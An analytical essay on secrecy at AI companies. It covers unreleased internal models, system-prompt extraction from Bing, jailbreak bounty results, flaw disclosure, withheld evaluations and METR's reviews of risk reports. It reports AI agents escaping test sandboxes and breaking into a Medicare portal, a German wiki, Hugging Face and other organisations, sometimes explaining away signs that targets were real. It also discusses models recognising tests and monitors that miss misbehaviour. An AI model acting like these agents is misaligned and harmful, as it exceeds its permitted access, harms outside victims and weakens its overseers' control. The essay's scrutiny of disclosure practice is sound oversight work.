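Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop the company from using it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report an unreleased model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

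By November the gap between unreleased and public models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

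Internal use prevents customers from misusing a model, but it leaves other dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) lists theft of the weights, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues its own aims while working on the company's systems. The last was speculative then, but OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face during testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

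Keeping a model unreleased addresses the danger of misuse by the public, but a company cannot claim this as evidence that it can control the model. Withholding the model may add to the danger if employees are less careful because no customer will see it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such models internal. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. The better AI becomes at building AI, the more a company gains by keeping its best model to itself. This reason would apply even to a harmless model, so keeping a model internal is weak evidence that the company thinks it is dangerous.

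### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the restricted release "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release the details. Critics also point to timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that, within a fortnight, both companies published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models and filed to sell shares.

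The companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models. When Fable 5 went on sale, it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. But outside evidence about the models' ability favours Anthropic over Schneier. AISI, which doesn't sell models, says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Schneier has a better case on Glasswing's results. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but without them outsiders couldn't check how much good the programme was doing.

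Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Four months after Altman's remark, OpenAI was making much the same argument as Anthropic. It then decided to offer Astra broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were trying to reassure governments and investors, so some caution may have been good business. Still, a company that wanted only publicity could have got it without a delay of weeks, which is expensive in a fast market.

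Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that executives were more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were a marketing stunt. His testimony is good evidence that the fear is real, but tests by an organization like AISI are a much better guide to whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

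### Hiding that a model exists

A company can keep a model's weights secret and still tell people that the model exists, what it can do and how the company uses it. Anthropic did this with Model 2. The reasons for hiding weights mostly don't apply to these facts, since reading them in a risk report doesn't let anyone run the model.

There are two reasons to keep an unreleased model secret. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives "some degree of security through obscurity", because a thief may not know what there is to steal. Competitors also learn from an announcement that an ability is achievable, so they may waste less time doubting it. The first reason is weak, because anyone capable of stealing weights from a leading AI company will assume that it has unreleased models. The second is stronger for details of how a model works than for the fact that it exists.

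Keeping a model secret also leaves the public and its representatives unable to prepare for it. METR gives the example of image generators. If people don't know that a model can produce photographs of events that never happened, they won't be suspicious enough of photographs, and whoever has the model will be able to fool them. Governments can't ask about the security of a model they have never heard of, and outside evaluators can't test it. Delaney and Acharya therefore want the US government to require companies to report on their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them. These reports could be confidential, which would address most of the concern about thieves and competitors.

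The companies' conduct also weakens the case for silence. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI has credited unreleased models with help on hundreds of proofs. Both companies revealed that they had much stronger models when the news was impressive, so they would find it hard to argue that it is dangerous to tell a regulator the same thing about a model that has misbehaved.

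## Secret safeguards and late reports of flaws and incidents

Anthropic can keep the weights of Claude Fable on its own servers, but every customer can probe the filters around the model. They can also probe the system prompt, because it shapes every answer they get. These safeguards are therefore hard to keep secret. There is a better case for temporarily keeping secret a new flaw in a safeguard, or an incident that a model has caused, provided that someone uses the time to repair the damage.

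### Designs, thresholds and blocked terms

A filter's design includes the subjects it looks for, how the company trained it, and whether it reads requests, answers or both. If a company publishes the design, competitors can build similar filters, and customers can find out why a harmless question got a weaker answer. Hall and colleagues argue that a good description also covers what a system does not protect against. Attackers learn from a published design too, but they can discover much of it by using the product. Defences that looked strong on a fixed set of test attacks have often failed once attackers could adapt to them.

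The exact score at which a filter blocks a request, or a list of blocked terms, is more like a key, because honest readers rarely need it and the company can change it quickly. Suppose outsiders need 10 days to work out a new list. If the company keeps the same list for a year, the list is secret for only the first 10 days. If the company replaces it every 30 days, the current list is secret a third of the time, and if the company replaces it every week, outsiders never work out a list while it is in use.

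A company can also measure how much protection secrecy adds. It can give one group of testers ordinary accounts, give another group the full design too, and compare how long each takes to get past the filter. If the first group takes 40 hours and the second takes 36, secrecy adds little. If the second group takes only 2 hours, secrecy is providing most of the protection and the company needs a better filter.

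### System prompts

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and gave it confidential instructions, known as a system prompt, about how to behave. Within about a day, a student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal them, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If publishing a prompt would be dangerous, perhaps because it contains a password, the dangerous part should be kept outside the prompt.

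A company can have a good commercial reason to hide a prompt, but that reason is unrelated to protecting the public. A small company's product may consist largely of a well-written prompt for someone else's model, and a competitor who saw the prompt could copy it in a minute.

Anthropic has published the main system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. In 2025 OpenAI and Google did not publish the prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini, though OpenAI published a long document on how its models should behave.

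xAI's published system prompt helped outsiders in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. They could see that xAI had just added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the company soon removed it. However, xAI blamed other instructions that a software change had brought back, so the published prompt was probably incomplete. Willison pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts also left something out, the instructions for using tools. A partial prompt is still useful, but the company should say what kind of material is missing.

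### Inviting people to attack

Some companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic tested a filter against *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question. In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a larger contest in which people tried to make AI agents from several companies break their rules.

| Test | Effort | Result |
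|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty, 2024 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Contest on 22 AI agents, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 60,000 successes |

The version of the filter in the private bounty also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Anthropic improved the filter and published a paper on the design before the public challenge began. In Anthropic's own test of 10,000 machine-written attacks, the new filter let through 4.4%, while the unprotected model let through 86%. People then beat the filter within a week. It still made attacks much harder, even though its design was public, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to learn where it was weak.

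A safeguard with a low failure rate offers little protection when attackers can keep trying. In the contest on agents, about 3.3% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and some targets were harder than others, but a company that quotes only the rate per attempt makes its safeguard look stronger than it is.

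OpenAI also offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI may have learned as much as Anthropic did, but outsiders depend on OpenAI to tell them the result. If a company allows neither public attacks nor independent testing, outsiders have only the company's own claims about its safeguards.

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards can delay a determined expert without stopping them, and a company can publish the length of that delay without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

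### Reporting flaws in AI models

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published, as they would for a software flaw. OpenAI could block the requests they had used, but it could not easily remove what the model had memorised. They had also extracted memorised text from other developers' models, so they sent those developers a draft of the paper.

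Usually one developer can write the patch for a software flaw. When a flaw affects models from several AI companies, each has to devise its own remedy, and the finder has to decide whom to warn. Companies that aren't warned will be unprepared when the flaw is published, but warning more companies makes a leak more likely. If the models are hosted, attackers at least don't get a patch they could compare with the old version to find the flaw.

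It is hard to decide when to end secrecy about a flaw that has no complete fix. If everyone waits for one, the public may never hear about the flaw. The finder could instead disclose by a set date that the flaw exists, which models it affects and how serious it is, but leave out the working attack method. Customers could then stop using the affected models for sensitive work. Attackers would also get a hint, as they did in the PHP case, but they would not get a working method.

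Some companies' terms of service discourage people from looking for such flaws, so in 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith researchers. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and would be kept from suspending their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Since a company might favour friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because most of the obstacles came from companies' terms of service, which companies could change themselves, rather than from copyright law.

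In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. The central body would be most useful for flaws shared by several models. It would also hold details of unrepaired flaws, so it would need good security.

By late 2026 only parts of this existed. OpenAI's policy for publicly cataloguing flaws in its software excludes jailbreaks and other ways round a model's rules, which it asks people to report through separate channels. In 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some of these reports. Researchers can therefore report weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but these need not be entered in the CVE catalogue, which can list flaws in OpenAI's web servers.

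### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed in public about what counts as responsible research. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours.

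*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, gives a fuller account that covers both sides. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about advanced models. It concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and said it had accessed as little data as possible.

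Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had not reached model weights, code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

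Both could be right about the time, because the 12 hours may not include the failed attempts. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the problem was significant and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic sells models to customers who care about security, so both had a commercial stake in the matter.

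Neither side gained much from keeping the flaw secret. Anthropic closed the route and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair, which presumably also helped other companies using the software. The remaining dispute is about what Cathedral did inside the systems. An independent reviewer could settle much of it by reading both companies' logs, without making salaries public. Under most bug bounties, the company writes the rules and judges whether a researcher has broken them. Longpre and colleagues wanted outside bodies to solve this problem.

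### Safety research kept inside companies

Companies also keep back research that could help others make their models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based on public reports and conversations with staff, expresses confidence that leading companies do this but much less confidence about why. It says lack of time probably explains most of the unpublished work, since a careful paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model.

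Some of this work is *dual-use*, meaning people could also use it to cause harm or build more powerful models. A study of how a model represents ideas internally might suggest ways to make the model more efficient. A report on a successful attack might help people repeat it. These are good reasons to limit who sees the work. However, a company that withholds a technique because it could speed up competitors may still use it to speed up its own models.

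The essay also suggests that companies may be keeping safety methods secret, which it calls *safety hoarding*. A company might do this to be known as the only safe developer, or to meet future rules more cheaply than its competitors. It might also hide a method that it finds too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it.

The evidence comes mostly from a few people, and they disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research on catastrophic risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, said that he had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that staff had grown wary of papers that made the company's Gemini model look worse than its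 rivals. Two Anthropic researchers said they had considerable freedom to publish, but one said that some work goes unpublished.

Dual-use concerns don't explain all of this. They would lead a company to withhold methods that could increase a model's abilities or help an attacker, whether or not the methods made the company look good. They don't justify delaying a paper because it makes a product look bad. A paper on an unsolved problem may be dangerous if it explains how to exploit the problem, but many such papers only show that the problem exists, which lets more people work on it.

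When research is too dangerous to publish, companies can compromise by sharing it with each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, announced that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. The essay points out that it is unclear how binding the agreement is, and that it doesn't appear to cover remedies. A company could therefore warn its competitors about a danger and keep its solution to itself. University researchers and small developers don't benefit directly, and outsiders can't see how much the members share.

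### Incidents and whom the delays protected

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information or patients' records.

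Anthropic handled its own incidents faster once it had found them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim heard | When the public heard |
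|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September | By 24 September |
| Three test incidents, Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay was a failure of detection, not a case of secrecy. OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past runs. It was also slow to detect an attack by its models on Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the attack had ended.

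The 29 days are much harder to justify. The portal was still vulnerable, and its owner couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about. OpenAI may have needed a few days to check that its account was accurate, but it could have sent a warning and corrected it later. Its silence protected it from embarrassment for a month, whether or not it intended that. Anthropic wrote to the victims in its own case three days after identifying them, though it had far fewer records to search.

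OpenAI also chose a poor way to tell the government. It emailed the inbox for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Emailing such an inbox is normal for a researcher reporting a flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had used this flaw to break in. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other organisations' software lets it contact national security bodies as well as the owner in some circumstances. A message to Australia's cyber agency would probably have reached senior officials sooner.

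Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it had told the government unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But his office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Some of that time was spent checking the flaw and starting repairs. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so officials had their own interest in controlling the news.

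In another case, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the incident similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case doesn't fit neatly into the categories of the EU's reporting code either. The lack of a clear standard explains why OpenAI might not have known how to report the incident, but not why it waited until Reuters had reported it.

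On 16 September, OpenAI published its own procedure for disclosing safety incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leaders if their superiors decide against disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties take longer and have no stated deadline, though the company may issue an early notice. Many cases with outside victims will therefore have no deadline.

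By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI published the newest case, from 6 October, within ten days, so it could by then report quickly.

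### Victims, regulators and technical detail

The people who should hear about an incident have different needs, so a single disclosure date doesn't suit them all. Victims need to know first, because they can close the hole, change passwords and warn their own customers. The company should tell them as soon as it has good reason to think its model broke in, even if it doesn't yet know how. A regulator can also receive a confidential report within days and check whether the company has told the victims.

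Technical details can wait, because describing an unfixed flaw helps readers exploit it. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and published a 37-page report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune (2026). The five-week delay was reasonable because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and the public had the basic facts.

The early announcement also helped people unaffected by OpenAI's incident. Anthropic began searching its records two days later and found its three incidents within another day. Neither of the two victims it could reach had noticed anything. The news that a model had escaped from a test was enough for Anthropic to start looking, without any exploit code. If OpenAI had announced the wiki incident when it first understood what had happened, other companies might have started their searches earlier.

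Fast disclosure can lead to mistakes. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. After a longer study, it withdrew that view and said the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its first search of about 141,000 runs had also missed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic blamed the early misreading partly on its wish to publish quickly, but it could have published the same facts on 30 July and left the explanation open.

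Anthropic published one transcript and at first withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations. That was a fair reason while the organisations were still repairing their systems, and names, addresses and passwords may need to stay secret permanently. Once those details are removed, it is a weaker reason to withhold a model's reasoning, which other developers could use to test their own monitors. OpenAI's account of the hospital data is useful to other developers in the same way. The agent had repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, and an automated grader still marked some of its answers correct, so other developers now know to check whether their own graders do the same.

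Companies can share some lessons without revealing whose model was involved. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies supplied anonymously. METR also found that many public accounts contain too little information to judge how serious an incident was. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine examples from other safety-critical industries, treats anonymity as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Anonymity suits near misses, which companies might otherwise not report, but not a completed break-in, because the victim needs to know whom to ask for the logs.

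## Withheld evaluations and redacted risk reports

An incident can reveal a model's abilities by accident, but companies also test for dangerous abilities deliberately, by setting their models tasks and scoring the results. They publish part of what they learn in risk reports and in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. A company that withholds an evaluation may be withholding the questions, the method or the results. A good reason to withhold the questions rarely justifies withholding the method or the results.

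| Part of an evaluation | Harm that publication could do | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Models learn the answers; a few questions teach dangerous skills | People who check that the test is sound |
| Method | A later model recognises a test of its behaviour; competitors learn how to get more out of a model | Anyone who has to judge what a score means |
| Results | Attackers learn which model to misuse; competitors learn how far ahead a company is | Customers, regulators and the public |

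### Test questions

Publishing test questions can inflate models' scores. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people copy and discuss popular tests, so a model may learn the answers even if its developer never meant to cheat. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured this effect by writing about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, so a high score on a public test isn't always inflated.

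Test makers hold some questions back. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its ARC-AGI puzzles for practice and keeps a private set for testing contestants' programs, which run without internet access. It calls another set "semi-private" because it uses that set to test commercial models, and the company under test could record the puzzles as they pass through its servers.

Some test questions are hazardous in themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues presented in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. They shared the questions with AI developers but did not publish them, although they did publish their method and results. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen for their own specialities. Readers learned, without seeing the answers, that a model could outdo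 specialists. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, by contrast, publicly released WMDP in 2024, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind and removed sensitive items. Anyone can run WMDP, but a high score is less direct evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

Keeping test questions secret meets Shannon's standard, because a test still works when everyone knows its design, as long as no one being tested knows the questions. The secrecy can also be temporary, since a test maker can publish old questions after replacing them.

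### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. The best models at the time solved under 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had forbidden it to disclose OpenAI's involvement until about the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material. It admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness.

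Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but it would not take a large leak to distort a score. If a model can really solve a share *t* of the problems and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, it scores

*c + (1 − c)t*.

A model that can solve 10% of the problems and has memorised one answer in six would score 25%. Epoch's remedy was to set aside 50 problems and withhold their solutions from OpenAI. A model that can solve 10% would have less than a 1% chance of getting 12 or more of those 50 right, so the set would expose a large distortion. It is too small to distinguish a model that can solve 25% from one that can solve 20%.

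In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's released version of o3, and it solved about 10% of the problems. There are innocent explanations for the difference from the score OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably gave it more computing power, and may have used a different selection of problems. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each of these mattered, because OpenAI had announced its score without the full method.

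Epoch was right to keep the problems secret, but hiding who had them protected no one from harm and made a score that may have been honest look suspect.

### Methods and results

How a model is tested can change whether it is found to be dangerous. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks in a very expensive setup, such as running it 1,000 times and taking a vote. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous. But readers who are told only that a model failed can't tell how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

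Methods are harder to publish for tests of behaviour, which might place a model in a fictional office and present it with a temptation. If the model detects the test, its good conduct proves little. This problem was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A published scenario could end up in the next model's training data and help that model recognise the test, so a company has a safety reason to withhold the full text and describe only the type of scenario and the scoring. The company must also keep the text out of its own training data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's mechanism for excluding such material failed repeatedly and that some evaluations leaked into training.

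Evaluation results rarely teach anyone how to do harm. An attacker who reads that a model is good at virology learns which model to use, but could have found that out by asking it virology questions. The exception is a result that reveals an open gap in a safeguard, which a company can withhold until it has closed the gap. Otherwise, withholding a finding that a model is dangerous mainly protects the company's sales.

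### Small, marked cuts in 2025

Risk reports mix methods and results with descriptions of a company's internal work, so a reader usually can't tell whether a redaction hides a danger or a competitive advantage. METR has read several of Anthropic's reports unredacted. For the 2025 pilot report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on four points.

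| Test | What it asks | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic cut, and how much? | Fairly small passages about filtering data, training, differences between model generations and internal research, each marked in place |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit the missing text? | Yes, all of it concerned misuse or was commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Is the trade between the company's legitimate interests and openness reasonable? | Yes, since publishing the text would have helped transparency or safety little, or harmed it |
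| Materiality | Does the missing text affect the reviewer's assessment? | Only estimates and details of how much the models differed |

The significant redactions covered Anthropic's reasons for thinking that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, or Opus 4.1 dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence. According to the final public version, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure of computing power that accounts for improved methods. That version also adds some details about Opus 4.1. Readers could see what kind of evidence was missing but couldn't check it, and METR's agreement that Opus 4.1 posed little risk depended on that evidence.

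METR's four tests don't measure whether secrecy protects anyone. METR's discussion of balance is mostly about how competitors might benefit from the missing details. A cut made only to protect trade secrets could pass all four tests if it was small and honestly marked. The tests are a fair way to judge whether a company has been reasonable with its readers, but passing them isn't evidence that the cuts made the world safer.

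The review also improved the public report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them by then. Readers benefited from those corrections without seeing any of the redacted text.

### Evidence that never entered the report

A company can withhold evidence by leaving it out of the draft, without redacting anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that were missing from the public one, so readers at least knew how many cuts there were. In contrast, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about models that automate research had no marked cuts for METR to judge, but much of the relevant evidence was not public.

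In the automated R&D section of its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the text did not adequately support this conclusion. According to METR's summary (2026), METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the published evidence alone. A section with no redactions can therefore leave readers less informed than one with several, without their being able to tell.

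### The report of August 2026

Anthropic has given the same two reasons for redacting text, misuse and commercial sensitivity, since the pilot report. It decides for itself whether the public benefit outweighs the commercial one. The August 2026 report's table of contents lists "redaction scope and transparency" among recent changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models.

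Much of what Anthropic chose to publish in August was embarrassing, which suggests that it did not redact mainly to avoid embarrassment. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors question and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the raw conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and another 378 came from deliberate exercises in attacking the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then corrected its February estimate of the risk from very low to low.

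That makes it harder to explain why Anthropic entirely removed the incident that Mythos 5 had ranked among the most informative in its review of the draft. In the 24-minute review, the model declared its conflict of interest and called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth saying more about two of them, neither of which was the missing incident.

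A review that a company's own model completed in under half an hour deserves limited weight. But because Anthropic published this one, readers already know that the incident happened and was important, so the redaction cannot be keeping its existence secret. Anthropic could summarize what the model tried to do, whether the monitoring caught it and how much harm followed, without naming a system or describing a technique. Even that may be dangerous, for instance if it would identify an outside victim whose flaw is still unfixed, but Anthropic could then say what kind of reason it has for withholding the summary.

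Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses members of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of these reports. It had not asked for one in August, and thezvi thought it should at least do so for the next report.

### What the withheld examples pointed to

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

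The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

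In 2025 the missing text had either mattered little to the conclusion or supported it, but now some of it was evidence against the conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold it, because an example of something a monitor missed can show a person or a model how to get past it, while an example of something it caught is usually harmless to publish. But withholding misses makes the published record too favourable, even when the company does it in good faith. Suppose a monitor caught 12 of 20 known cases of misbehaviour, and the company publishes ten cases, nine of them caught. Readers will estimate a success rate of 90% when the true rate is 60%. The company can correct this by publishing the total number of cases caught and missed, which helps an attacker very little. Anthropic let Jurkovic and colleagues correct the impression in general terms without revealing the examples,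 so it could have included a similar warning in August.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can also expose gaps a company didn't know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff missed the fourth break-in by the company's models in their first search and found it because they were collecting records for METR.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

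The most thorough review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, AI may improve too fast for safety work, regulators or other companies to keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the staff saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models.

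Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks that can be scored. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
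| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same kind of index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

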